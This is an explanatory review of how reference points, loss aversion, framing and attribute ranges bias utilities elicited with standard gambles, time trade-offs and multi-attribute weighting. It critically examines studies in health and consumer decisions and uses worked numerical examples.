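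Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) discuss a simpler rule, MaxMin, under which people find the worst outcome of each option and take the better of these as their reference point. This is the best result they can be sure of getting. Baillon and colleagues say the evidence from medical decisions favours this rule over expectations. In the standard gamble, it picks out the sure outcome, as the fixed-option rule does. In an ordinary lottery equivalent, the worst outcome of both gambles is death, so death is the reference point and loss aversion plays no part. This agrees with what Bleichrodt and colleagues found among their students.

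The rule implies that loss aversion would raise the utilities from the lottery equivalent that produced the Spanish values for the SF-6D, much as it does in a standard gamble. In that lottery equivalent, the stimulus lottery gives full health or the illness, and the other gamble gives full health or death. For any illness better than death, the best guaranteed result is the illness, so the illness becomes the reference point and death counts as a loss. However, Rodríguez-Míguez and colleagues also used lotteries of this kind, and full health fitted their data better than the illness as the reference point, so the rule doesn't seem to hold there.

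### A recent study that leaves the question open

Researchers have also begun to use standard gambles outside health. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 300 people in the UK, 297 of whom gave usable responses, to find out whether a rise in life satisfaction from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale is worth as much as a rise from 6 to 8. Governments assume it is when they average such scores.

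Cooper and colleagues described five lives. In the best, life A, a person loves their well-paid job, enjoys their family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. In the worst, life E, a person is physically unable to work and always feels lonely. Participants compared living each life for certain with a gamble between the next better life and the next worse one. For life E, the worse outcome was death. The risk of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps (1 in 5, 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in a million) until the person accepted the gamble. The researchers chained the answers to get utilities. Participants then answered similar questions as a policymaker, choosing between the same life for everyone and a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off.

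The researchers treat the sure life as the reference point and calculate λ as the fall in utility from the sure life to the worse one, divided by the rise from the sure life to the better one. But they derive those utilities from the gambles by assuming expected utility, so for neighbouring lives λ is just the odds at which the person accepts the gamble, (1 − p)/p, where p is the risk of the worse life. Excluding gambles with death, the median λ was 2.2 for personal choices and 4.0 for policy choices.

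The λ of 2.2 depends on which risks the researchers offered, so its closeness to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 doesn't confirm their figure. Anybody who refused a risk of 1 in 2 and accepted 1 in 5 got a λ of 2.2, because the researchers placed the point of indifference midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, at about 32%. The next step in the series of risks would have given a λ of 6.1.

The study also cannot distinguish loss aversion from curved utility. Suppose a person with life C demands those odds before risking life D for a chance of life B. Moving from C to D may really be 2.2 times as bad as moving from C to B is good, in which case averaging satisfaction scores is a mistake. Or the two moves may be equally large and the person gives losses 2.2 times the weight, in which case averaging may be perfectly reasonable. Cooper and colleagues explicitly leave this choice to the reader.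 They checked how sensitive their results were to probability weighting, but had to extrapolate because they could find no published estimates of the weights for risks below 1 in 100.

The comparison between personal and policy choices is more informative because both were measured with the same kind of question. Most participants (73%) were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, and loss aversion could not explain that difference if it were equally strong in both sets of questions. However, the personal questions always came first, and people may weigh losses more heavily when they decide for others.

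The researchers could easily have separated the two readings by fixing the gamble and asking for the sure score that is equally good. This was possible for the half of the participants who saw the lives as scores from 0 to 10 that they themselves had assigned, because a score, unlike a description of a life, can be adjusted. If the curve really bends, both forms of the question should show the same bend, but a bend produced by loss aversion should shrink or disappear once the sure outcome is no longer fixed.

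## Reference points people bring with them: own health and expected lifespan

People also bring reference points to a question. In the arthritis interviews by van Osch and Stiggelbout, nearly half of the classified remarks used good health, which the respondents already had, as the reference point. A person may also compare an outcome with how long they expect to live, or with the years they need to finish something. Two people with different reference points can therefore give different utilities for an illness even if they agree about how bad it is.

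### Own health

Suppose four people agree that an illness has a utility of 0.70. They take probabilities at face value, weigh losses 2.25 times as much as gains, and use their own health as the reference point. Each answers a standard gamble, choosing between the illness for certain and a gamble that results in either full health or death.

| Utility of the person's own health | How the person sees the illness | Chance of full health at indifference |
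| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | A gain of 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.70 | No change | 84% |
| 0.90 | A loss of 0.20 | 74% |
| 1.00 | A loss of 0.30 | 70% |

For the person in the first row, full health is a gain of 0.50 and death is a loss of 0.50, which loss aversion increases to 1.125. The options are equally good when 0.20 = 0.50p − 1.125(1 − p), so p is 82%. The overestimate is largest for the person who has the illness. It disappears for the person in full health, because loss aversion then affects both options equally and cancels out.

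Prospect theory also has an effect in the same direction because each further step away from the reference point counts a little less than the one before. To someone in poor health, the first improvements seem the largest, so an intermediate state looks closer to full health. Someone in good health sees the first declines as the largest, so the same state looks worse. The effect is fairly small with the curve Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. A state halfway between poor and full health would seem 54% of the way up to the person in poor health and 46% to the person in good health.

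Lenert, Treadwell and Schwartz (1999), in *Associations Between Health Status and Utilities: Implications for Policy*, examined how patients' own health relates to the utilities they assign, using a survey of patients with depressive illnesses at three large primary care practices. The 139 patients who completed it valued their own health and three hypothetical states. Patients in poorer health gave the intermediate states higher standard gamble utilities than patients in better health, while utilities for the best and worst states were similar in both groups.

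That is what one would expect if people compare outcomes with their own health. But the researchers compared different patients at a single point in time, and sicker patients may differ in other ways, such as knowing more about living with an illness. Patients in poor health valued their own state more highly than the hypothetical state most like it, and patients in good health did the opposite. Van Osch and Stiggelbout's healthy respondents fairly often expected to get used to arthritis by changing their interests or taking painkillers. Patients who have already adapted might give higher utilities even if they don't use their own health as a reference point.

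### Expected lifespan

Most research on expected lifespan uses the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up for better health, often starting from ten years with an illness.

Several studies found that people who expect to live longer give up fewer years. One explanation is that ten years already falls far short of what they expect, so they are reluctant to lose any more. But people who expect a long life may also differ in health or outlook. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020), in *Living up to expectations*, therefore gave each person two versions of the same question. For example, someone who expects to die at 80 imagines having ten years left to live, first at age 70 and then at age 80. Giving up years is a loss in the first version, but in the second it only reduces a bonus.

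Suppose a person has the same loss aversion as before and an illness with a utility of 0.70. If every year counts equally, they should give up three of the bonus years for full health, or accept a 30% risk of death in a standard gamble. For years before the expected age of death, they should give up only 1.6 years or accept a 16% risk. This calculation treats better health as an ordinary gain and applies loss aversion only to lost years.

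The prediction for the time trade-off becomes stronger if years count most when they are close to the expected age of death, because the person would give up those years in the first version and the years furthest beyond that age in the second. The prediction for the standard gamble is less clear because people usually distort probabilities less for losses than for gains, which could make them accept a higher risk of death in the first version and offset some or all of the loss aversion.

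Lipman and colleagues put these questions to 102 business students in Rotterdam, then to 328 people aged 60 or over, mostly in the UK and the US. In both groups the median expected age of death was 85. The table shows the median answers for three health states.

| Group and health state | Years given up, before expected death | Years given up, after expected death | Risk accepted, before expected death | Risk accepted, after expected death |
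| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, mildest | 2.1 | 4.0 | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| Students, middle | 3.2 | 5.0 | 21% | 25% |
| Students, most severe | 5.0 | 6.0 | 31.5% | 38% |
| Aged 60 or over, mildest | 1.2 | 2.9 | 10% | 10% |
| Aged 60 or over, middle | 2.0 | 3.3 | 12% | 13% |
| Aged 60 or over, most severe | 3.1 | 4.9 | 21% | 22% |

In the time trade-off, both groups gave up significantly fewer years before the expected age of death, which raised the average utility by 0.15 to 0.23 among students and by about 0.10 among older people. In the standard gamble, the students also accepted significantly less risk, but the older group did not. About a third of the older people accepted less risk before the expected age of death, and a similar share accepted more. The paper's abstract describes the effect on both methods but omits this exception.

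Because loss aversion and probability weighting affect standard gamble utilities in opposite directions, the theory is consistent with either result. It can explain the difference between the groups only if older people are less loss averse, or if their probability weighting differs more between gains and losses, and the researchers measured neither. Earlier studies suggest that older people are more loss averse, which would predict a larger effect. Lipman and colleagues also suggest that the older group's utilities may have been too close to 1 to rise further. That could explain the result for the mildest state, but people accepted a risk of more than 20% to avoid the most severe one, so utilities for that state could still have risen.

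The student results also have problems, because people aged about 20 had to imagine being 75 or 85 and received course credit however carefully they answered. They were willing to give up four of ten bonus years to avoid slight problems with walking and usual activities, which implies a utility of 0.60 for that state, compared with 0.88 in the Dutch public's valuations.

A simpler explanation for the time trade-off results is that people may want to reach 88 but care much less about reaching 90, so they readily give up the last two years. This preference would not change the answers to the standard gamble under the QALY model, because the illness and full health both last ten years. The effect among the students, if it is real, therefore needs another explanation.

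Other studies give only partial support. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, asked members of the British public to value osteoarthritis states over ten years and over their own remaining life expectancy. Utilities tended to be lower over the remaining life expectancy, as they would be if people consider a ten-year life a loss. But the students in Murcia gave higher standard gamble utilities when an illness lasted longer.

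*Subjective health expectations of patients with age-related macular degeneration* reports no correlation between how long patients with this eye disease expected to live and their time trade-off answers. Lipman (2022), in *Expect Nothing*, had 197 adults value health states for a ten-year-old child and found that the adults' own expected lifespans had little influence. The second result is easier to reconcile with the theory, because an adult's expected age of death is not an obvious reference point for a child's life.

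Researchers often assume a different reference point. Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017), in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, had 550 Dutch adults trade years of life for income, and modelled ten more years at their current income as the reference point. They concluded that people were loss averse about both health and money. But a 30-year-old who expects to live to 85 could equally well see ten more years as a loss of 45 years.

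Reluctance to give up years may not depend on a reference point. Stalmeier and Roudijk (2024), in *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, suggest that time tradeoff questions make people think about death. People suppress such thoughts by drawing on their self-esteem and cultural values, and the value of prolonging life could then affect how many years they are willing to trade.

### Years needed for a goal

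Some people care most about living until their children are grown up. Suppose a parent needs 20 more years for this. Ten years for certain is too short, so an even chance of 20 years or immediate death may look attractive. But when the parent is offered 30 years for certain or an even chance of 20 or 40, every outcome is long enough, and there is little reason to gamble. The same person would appear risk-seeking in the first question and risk-averse in the second.

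van Osch, van den Hout and Stiggelbout (2006), in *Exploring the reference point in prospect theory*, found this pattern in average answers. They interviewed 45 people, evidently the same ones who took part in the arthritis interviews, about gambles on years in good health. Each person gave seven certainty equivalents by the halving procedure that analysts use for money, starting from an even chance of their remaining life expectancy or death within a week.

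The average answer lay 54% of the way from the worse outcome to the better one in the gambles over the shortest periods, but only 29% of the way in those over the longest. A risk-neutral person would have answered 50% in both.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's answers and took the reference point to be where risk seeking turned into risk aversion. The average reference point was 14.3 years. Seventeen people had mentioned a goal with a definite period, such as 20 years to raise their children. The length of that period explained 66% of the variation in their reference points. Other goals included finishing a PhD and enjoying retirement, and a 72-year-old woman wanted to live long enough to look after her dog until it died.

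The correlation is striking, but it comes from only 17 people. The researchers also had to assume expected utility to draw the curves and prospect theory to interpret them, which they acknowledge is inconsistent. Because later questions used earlier answers, an error in the first answer could have affected the whole curve.

In the recorded remarks, a separate source of evidence, the reference point was the sure number of years on offer in 61% of cases, the worse outcome of the gamble in 22%, and the better outcome in 17%. Nobody used death within a week, which counts against the idea that people take death as the reference point in certainty equivalence. The frequent use of the sure number of years also counts against the fixed-option rule, because that number changed with every answer while the gamble stayed the same. But the changes may have drawn attention to the number, and someone who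 names a figure directly might think differently. In the first question, which produced few such remarks, people most often started from their life expectancy.

### Survival and mortality

The wording of a question may change a person's reference point even when their health and plans stay the same. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982) is the best-known example. It asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some saw how many patients would die, and others saw how many would survive.

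| Treatment | Deaths out of 100 during treatment | Deaths within one year | Deaths within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | 10 | 32 | 66 |
| Radiation therapy | 0 | 23 | 78 |

Overall, 75% preferred surgery when they saw survival figures and 58% when they saw mortality figures. Prospect theory can explain this if the wording sets the reference point, because differences seem larger near that point. For people who read about deaths, the reference point is zero deaths, so the difference between 0 and 10 deaths during treatment seems larger than the difference between 66 and 78 deaths after five years. For people who read about survivors, it is zero survivors, so the difference between 34 and 22 survivors after five years seems larger than the difference between 90 and 100 survivors of treatment. Surgery therefore looks better in the survival version, where its higher risk during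 treatment seems smaller and its five-year advantage seems larger.

In *Numbers do not add up!* (2021), Macchi and Zulato offer a different explanation, that people misread the mortality figures. The 32 deaths within a year of surgery include the 10 during treatment, but many people add them together. They get 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths from surgery and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 from radiation therapy, so radiation therapy wrongly seems safer in the long run. People don't make this mistake with survival figures, because those alive after a year are obviously among those who survived treatment.

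Macchi and Zulato first repeated the original comparison with 150 students and found an even larger effect, with 81% choosing surgery in the survival version and 20% in the mortality version. Students of medicine and statistics were not immune. With another 180 students, the researchers compared the original wording with one that listed only the additional deaths in each period:

| Wording | Chose surgery, survival figures | Chose surgery, mortality figures |
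| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64% | 22% |
| Additional deaths listed separately | 73% | 71% |

In a third study, 430 people saw only mortality figures. With the original wording, 52% said that the numbers did not add up, compared with about 11% when the deaths were listed separately. Misreading is therefore a convincing explanation for most of the effect in these Italian samples, but it may explain less of the original effect, which was much smaller. In two earlier studies that also separated the deaths by period, the effect remained in one but not in the other.

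Later studies often found the effect, but they don't establish its cause. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw only mortality figures chose surgery less often than those who saw survival figures or both. The survival figures could have corrected a misreading of the mortality figures or supplied a second reference point. Stating the chances of both survival and death in a standard gamble would guard against either problem.

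### Patients or the public

If people compare an illness with their own health, patients and the public will give it different utilities, and whose utilities are used can affect which treatments receive funding. In *Health Values and Prospect Theory*, Treadwell and Lenert (1999) reviewed research on health values and found mixed support for prospect theory. They argued that, under the theory, the public underestimates the benefit of health improvements compared with patients. Stratmann-Schoene and Klose (2001) replied that this holds only for some preference functions, and that a respondent's current health is not in general the right reference point.

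An example based on the depressed patients' pattern shows why the direction can vary. Suppose patients and the public both give a severe state a utility of 0.20, but patients give an intermediate state 0.70 and the public gives it 0.55. Moving someone from the severe state to the intermediate one gains 0.50 by the patients' values and 0.35 by the public's. Moving someone from the intermediate state to full health gains 0.30 by the patients' values and 0.45 by the public's. Using the public's values would therefore favour treatments for milder illness over those that partly relieve severe illness. Lenert and colleagues warned that this could amount to discrimination against the sick.

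Whether patients' values are more accurate than healthy people's depends on why the two differ. Patients may know from experience that life with the illness is better than healthy people imagine, which would be a good reason to use their values. But if the difference comes from loss aversion in the standard gamble, patients' values are more distorted. In the example with four people, the person with the illness answered 84%, while the healthy person gave the correct answer of 70%.

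Expected lifespan complicates the comparison further. The patients with macular degeneration expected to live another 10.4 years on average, so a ten-year question would cover almost all the life they expected. For most younger members of the public, living only ten more years would mean dying early. Even if both groups agreed about the illness, they might give different utilities for it. Researchers could use each person's own expected lifespan instead, but the figure they get depends on how they ask. In a representative Dutch sample, Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016), in *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, obtained an average of 80.2 years when people named an age directly, and 83.6 years when they gave their chances of reaching various ages.

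## Weighting several attributes with lotteries, and the trouble with extreme levels

Most of the questions so far asked people to value a whole outcome at once, such as a described state of arthritis. This becomes impossible when outcomes have many attributes. Six attributes with five levels each make 15,625 outcomes, too many to ask one person about. For the SF-6D, researchers avoided asking about every outcome by fitting a statistical model to many people's answers, but an analyst who wants one person's utilities usually values each attribute separately and then adds up the results. To put the attributes on a common scale, the analyst has to ask about some strange combinations, such as perfect mobility with the worst possible mood.

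### Splitting an outcome into attributes

In the additive form, the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum:

u(x) = k₁ × v₁(x₁) + k₂ × v₂(x₂) + … + kₙ × vₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the level of the first attribute, and v₁ is its local value function, which runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The scaling constant k₁ is the utility a person gains when the first attribute goes from its worst level to its best. If utility is 0 when every attribute is at its worst level and 1 when every attribute is at its best, the constants add up to 1.

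Suppose health has only two attributes, mobility with a constant of 0.4 and mood with a constant of 0.6. Someone halfway up the mobility scale and 0.8 of the way up the mood scale has a utility of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. With six attributes of five levels each, the analyst needs 23 numbers, made up of three intermediate values per attribute and five constants (the sixth follows from the others). Valuing every combination of levels separately would take more than 15,000.

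The additive form is correct only if a person cares about the chances of each attribute's levels and not about how the levels combine. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of the best mobility with the best mood or the worst mobility with the worst mood. A second gives an even chance of the best mobility with the worst mood or the worst mobility with the best mood. Both offer a 50% chance of the best mobility and a 50% chance of the best mood, so they have the same expected utility under the additive form. Someone who prefers the second gamble because it can't leave them with the worst of both has preferences that the additive form can't represent.

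When the form holds, most of the elicitation can use local questions, which mention only one attribute. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) show why in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*. Suppose a person compares moderate mobility for certain with a gamble between the best and worst mobility, with everything else staying the same. Mood adds the same amount to both sides and cancels, so the question needn't mention it. If the person is indifferent at a 70% chance of the best mobility, moderate mobility has a local value of 0.7.

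The analyst can't determine from local answers whether mobility matters more than mood. Braziunas and Boutilier note that this requires at least a few global questions, which describe full outcomes.

### A lottery for each scaling constant

The usual global question is a standard gamble in which the sure option is a corner outcome, with one attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. The gamble gives the all-best outcome with probability p and the all-worst outcome otherwise. To find the constant for mood, the analyst asks what p makes these equally good:

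- being immobile with a perfect mood, for certain
- a chance p of full mobility with a perfect mood, and otherwise immobility with the worst mood

The sure outcome has a utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the gamble has a utility of p, so the person is indifferent at p = 0.6, which is the scaling constant. The same holds for any number of attributes, because an attribute at its worst level adds nothing to the utility.

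This is a standard gamble, so it has all the problems described earlier. If the person takes the corner outcome as the reference point and weighs losses 2.25 times as much as gains, they will answer 77% for mood instead of 60%, and 60% for mobility instead of 40%. The two constants then add up to 1.37 instead of 1, and an analyst who assumes expected utility would wrongly conclude that the additive form doesn't fit.

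### Dead, but without any bleeding

Corner outcomes also create another difficulty. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) applies the method to a computer system that helps choose how to manage deep venous thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. The system evaluates each strategy on four attributes: death, bleeding, pulmonary embolism (a clot that reaches the lungs) and cost, up to $50,000.

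To find the constant for bleeding, the system has the user compare a corner outcome with a gamble. In the corner outcome, the patient has an embolism, incurs costs of $50,000 and dies, but does not bleed. The gamble results in either none of these four problems or all of them, and the user states what chance of avoiding all four would make it just as good as the corner outcome.

Probably no one could have a considered opinion about this. Doctors and patients know what bleeding means to someone who survives it, but they have never had to decide how much better it is to die without bleeding than with it. The answers also have to be very precise. In Ha and Haddawy's example, the constants are 0.01 for bleeding and 0.02 for embolism. The system uses only their ratio, 1/2, to discard 66 of the 91 strategies still under consideration. If the user had answered 0.02 instead of 0.01 for bleeding,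 the ratio would have been 1.

Other corner outcomes are odd because they combine attribute levels that rarely occur together. People who can't leave their bed are seldom in a perfect mood, and the cheapest hotel in a city seldom has the best rooms. Respondents who find a description unbelievable may silently change the stated levels until the outcome makes sense to them, and then value the changed version. Field studies in health and consumer research have examined this possibility.

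### A constructed example

An example with invented numbers shows how large the resulting error can be. A respondent's true constants are 0.4 for mobility and 0.6 for mood, the additive form holds, and the respondent maximises expected utility without bias. But the respondent can't believe that an immobile person could have a perfect mood, so when the analyst describes that outcome, the respondent pictures someone whose mood is only 0.7 of the way up the scale.

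The pictured outcome has a utility of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the respondent answers 42% instead of 60%. The analyst records 0.42 as the constant for mood and, because the constants should add up to 1, assigns the remaining 0.58 to mobility, which wrongly gives mobility more weight than mood.

Suppose the analyst then compares a treatment that improves mobility by half its range with one that improves mood by half its range. The mood treatment is better, with a true gain of 0.30 against 0.20, but with the recorded constants the mobility treatment seems better, by 0.29 to 0.21. The recorded constants distort the comparison even though neither treatment leaves anyone immobile with a perfect mood, because the constants enter into the utility of every outcome.

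A careful analyst would also ask about the other corner outcome, full mobility with the worst mood. If the respondent takes that description literally, the answer is 40%. The two constants add up to 0.82, and the analyst can see that something is wrong. But someone who expects mood to follow mobility may find this outcome hard to believe too:

| Sure outcome as described | What the respondent pictures | Answer |
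| --- | --- | --- |
| Immobile, perfect mood | Immobile, mood at 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% |
| Fully mobile, worst mood | Fully mobile, mood at 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% |

Now the constants add up to exactly 1. The usual check finds nothing wrong, although both constants are off by 0.18.

### An altered question or a real interaction?

A respondent may also answer 42% for a perfectly good reason. Some people may accept that a person can be immobile with a perfect mood, but think that a good mood is worth less to someone who can't go out and enjoy it. The two attributes then interact, and 0.42 is the correct utility of the corner outcome. If the same respondent gives the other corner 0.40, the missing 0.18 appears only when both attributes are good:

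u = 0.40 × mobility + 0.42 × mood + 0.18 × mobility × mood

This is a case of the multiplicative form, which Ha and Haddawy give as the alternative to the additive one. It adds a single constant K for interaction:

1 + K × u(x) = [1 + K × k₁ × v₁(x₁)] × … × [1 + K × kₙ × vₙ(xₙ)]

K is positive (here about 1.07) when the corner answers add up to less than 1, and the attributes are then worth more together than apart. K is negative when the answers add up to more than 1, and the additive form applies when K = 0.

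So an analyst who receives answers of 42% and 40% can explain them in two ways. The respondent may have altered the description, in which case the additive form is right and the 42% applies to a different state from the one described. Or the attributes may interact, in which case the 42% is right and the additive form is wrong. A treatment that takes immobile patients from the worst mood to the best raises utility by 0.60 under the first explanation, but only by 0.42 under the second.

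Comparing two even-chance gambles can't reliably show whether the respondent altered the description or the attributes interact, because one of the gambles consists of the two corner outcomes. The respondent in the table would value that gamble at (0.42 + 0.58)/2 = 0.50, as the additive form predicts. Measuring the value of mood at a moderate level of mobility is more useful, because good and bad moods are both easy to imagine there. With mobility halfway up the scale, the full improvement in mood would be worth 0.60 to the respondent who altered the description, and 0.42 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.51 to the one for whom the attributes interact. The analyst can also ask what the respondent had in mind.

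The thrombosis question probably involves a real interaction. Many people would say that bleeding makes no difference to a patient who dies anyway, so they would answer 0%. In the additive form, bleeding then has a constant of 0, so it doesn't count for survivors either.

### Extreme levels and attention

Corner questions also put every attribute at one end of its range, and the width of that range can change how much attention the attribute gets. Economists have proposed two opposite effects. A wide range may draw attention to an attribute, so that people give it too much weight, or it may make any given difference look smaller, so that people give the attribute too little weight.

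Both effects occur in experiments. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, estimated that the average participant would pay around 17% more when the choice set included an extra, seemingly irrelevant option. The result fits the second effect, because a wider range of prices makes a given price difference look smaller.

Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, suspected that the number of attributes determines which effect is stronger. They had 1,603 people online rank four work contracts. Two contracts stayed the same, one with higher pay and the other with less work. The other two were extreme and widened the range of either pay or work. When the contracts involved only pay and one kind of task, the ranges had no detectable effect on how people ranked the two fixed contracts. With two more kinds of task, people gave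 more weight to whichever attribute had the wider range. Time pressure had the same effect even with two attributes.

If this carries over to lottery questions, respondents faced with many attributes will exaggerate the constants that are already large, because those belong to the attributes with the widest utility ranges. In simpler questions, they may not distort the constants, or may understate the large ones. But the result may not carry over, because the participants ranked contracts rather than judging gambles, and no contract combined the best level of one attribute with the worst levels of all the others.

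### Answers that ignore the range

A scaling constant is the value of moving between two particular levels, so it has to change when the levels do. Suppose the analyst replaces "immobile" as the worst level of mobility with "walks with a stick", which is halfway up the old scale. Moving from the worst to the best level of mobility is now worth 0.2 instead of 0.4, while the same move for mood is still worth 0.6. Rescaled to add up to 1, the constants become 0.25 for mobility and 0.75 for mood. In an extreme case given by Ha and Haddawy, all available flights cost between $500 and $510, so cost should have a weight of practically zero, however careful the traveller is with money.

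People don't adjust an attribute's weight nearly enough when its range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and compared the change in people's weights with the change that the theory requires. The adjustment was too small with both methods they tested, but it was larger when they inferred the weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports their results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the full adjustment. The values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

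How people are asked makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. In the simplest, people rated how important each attribute was. With swing weights, they rated how much each improvement from worst to best was worth. With trade-offs, they stated how much of one attribute would make up for a change in another. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. A drawback of trade-offs was that they gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

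An index of 0.62 may sound acceptable, but Monat shows that it can still produce a bad decision. A buyer is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. In general, the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The most expensive car is clearly the best in everything but price. If the analyst scores each attribute from 0 to 10 over the range of these three cars, a difference of $200 counts for the full ten points:

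| Adjustment of the weights to the range | Weight of price | Score of the $16,100 car | Score of the $15,900 car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (index 0) | 0.70 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Partial (index 0.62) | 0.51 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Full (index 1) | 0.18 | 8.2 | 1.8 |

Only the full adjustment favours the car that nearly everyone would choose.

One explanation for these results is that people have a range of their own in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and found that the weights hardly changed with the range. They suggested that people think of a plausible range and see no reason to change their weights when the list of options changes a little. Respondents would then be replacing the analyst's levels with more sensible ones, much as they do when they silently alter a corner outcome. But von Nitzsch and Weber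 found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than those elicited over other ranges.

Monat proposes using a wide, fixed range. The buyer names an excellent price and a terrible one, say $12,000 and $20,000, and states importance weights as usual. In a test with 42 people, all ranked three similar cars in the order Monat considered correct, while with swing weights six people reversed the two cheaper cars. Monat had deliberately chosen cars with nearly identical prices, where narrow ranges cause the most trouble. In lottery questions, however, widening the range makes the corner outcomes harder to believe.

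Fischer's three methods didn't involve gambles, so his figures don't apply directly to lotteries. Like a swing question, a corner question states both ends of each range, so it might do better than a plain importance rating. But then the methods that make people pay attention to the range also present them with extreme combinations.

### Where the adjustment starts

The attribute against which an analyst measures the others can also affect the weights. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports a study of this with 336 people in six European countries. The participants imagined choosing an apartment with a monthly rent of €600 to €1,500, a commute of 5 to 15 km and a shopping centre 100 to 500 metres away. They first ranked the three corner outcomes, such as the lowest rent with the longest commute and the most distant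 shops, and 85% put the one with the lowest rent first.

Each participant then adjusted one attribute from its worst level until two apartments seemed equally good. One participant, for example, considered a 5 km commute at €1,500 as good as a 15 km commute at €1,000. Sun and colleagues expected the worst level to anchor people, so that they would stop adjusting too soon. If people adjust the rent and stop too soon, a small cut in rent seems to make up for the whole difference in commute, which makes the commute look unimportant. In the reverse procedure, people shorten the commute until it makes up for the whole difference in distance to the shops, and stopping too soon makes the commute look too important.

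The average weights differed in the way they had predicted:

| Attribute | Measured with the most important attribute | Measured against the least important attribute | Both sets of answers combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most important | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Middle | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Least important | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

These differences are small on average but large for some individuals. In one case, the weight of the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two procedures. Sun and colleagues also used each participant's weights to rank simulated sets of five apartments. The average correlation between the rankings from the two procedures was 0.69, which means that the procedures ranked about 15% of pairs of apartments in opposite orders.

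The experiment shows that the choice of measuring stick affects the results, but it doesn't show that anchoring is the cause. Participants always started from the worst level, so there was no comparison group with a different starting point. Random error could also explain part of the gap. In the second procedure, the analyst calculates the weight of the middle attribute by dividing by the participant's answer, and dividing by a noisy number raises the average result.

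Sun and colleagues recommend combining both sets of answers so that the opposite errors partly cancel. For the two most important attributes, the combined weights lie between those from the two procedures, but we can't tell whether they are more accurate because nobody knows the participants' true weights. When there are only three attributes, the combined weight for the least important one always equals its weight from the second procedure.

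There were no gambles here either, but an analyst searching for a probability must also choose a starting value. A ping-pong search should guard against the same problem.

### Starting from a familiar outcome

Corner outcomes are not the only way to find scaling constants. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), Braziunas and Boutilier define the constant as a difference between two utilities:

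kᵢ = u(attribute i at its best, the rest at reference levels) − u(attribute i at its worst, the rest at reference levels)

The reference levels come from a reference outcome that the analyst chooses. This is commonly the all-worst outcome, which makes the second utility 0, so the formula gives the ordinary corner question. But Braziunas and Boutilier point out that any salient outcome works, such as the person's current one.

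Suppose a traveller's constants are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for journey time and 0.2 for legroom. The traveller's usual flight costs $600, takes 10 hours and has a standard seat. These levels have local values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, so the flight has a utility of 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.06 = 0.52.

With the all-worst flight as the reference outcome, the question about journey time uses the fastest flight, at the highest price and with the most cramped seat. Its utility is 0.30. With the usual flight as the reference outcome, the traveller values two flights that both cost $600 and have a standard seat. The 6-hour flight has a utility of 0.61 and the 20-hour flight has a utility of 0.31. The difference is again 0.30, because price and legroom add the same 0.31 to both flights.

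In theory, then, the choice of reference outcome can't affect the constants or the ranking of flights, provided that utility is additive. If mobility and mood interact as in the earlier formula, improving mood is worth 0.42 with immobility as the reference level and 0.60 with full mobility. Braziunas and Boutilier handle interactions by grouping the interacting attributes and valuing their combinations together. The groups may overlap. In a local question about one group, any attributes that link it to other groups stay at their reference levels.

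In practice, the choice may affect the answers even when the additive form holds. A familiar reference outcome makes the sure option easier to picture and gives the respondent less reason to alter it. The familiar outcome may also become the reference point, so the traveller sees a longer journey as a loss and a shorter one as a gain. The table shows the constants for a traveller who weighs losses 2.25 times as much as gains and does not distort probabilities. In the corner questions the reference point is the sure outcome, and in the other questions it is the usual flight.

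| Attribute | True constant | From corner questions | From questions built on the usual flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Journey time | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Legroom | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The usual flight gives much better results here, but still with some error. Journey time gets too much weight because the usual flight is already fairly fast, so most of the range is a loss relative to it, while legroom gets too little because most of its range is a gain. A traveller with the same utilities but a different usual flight would give different constants.

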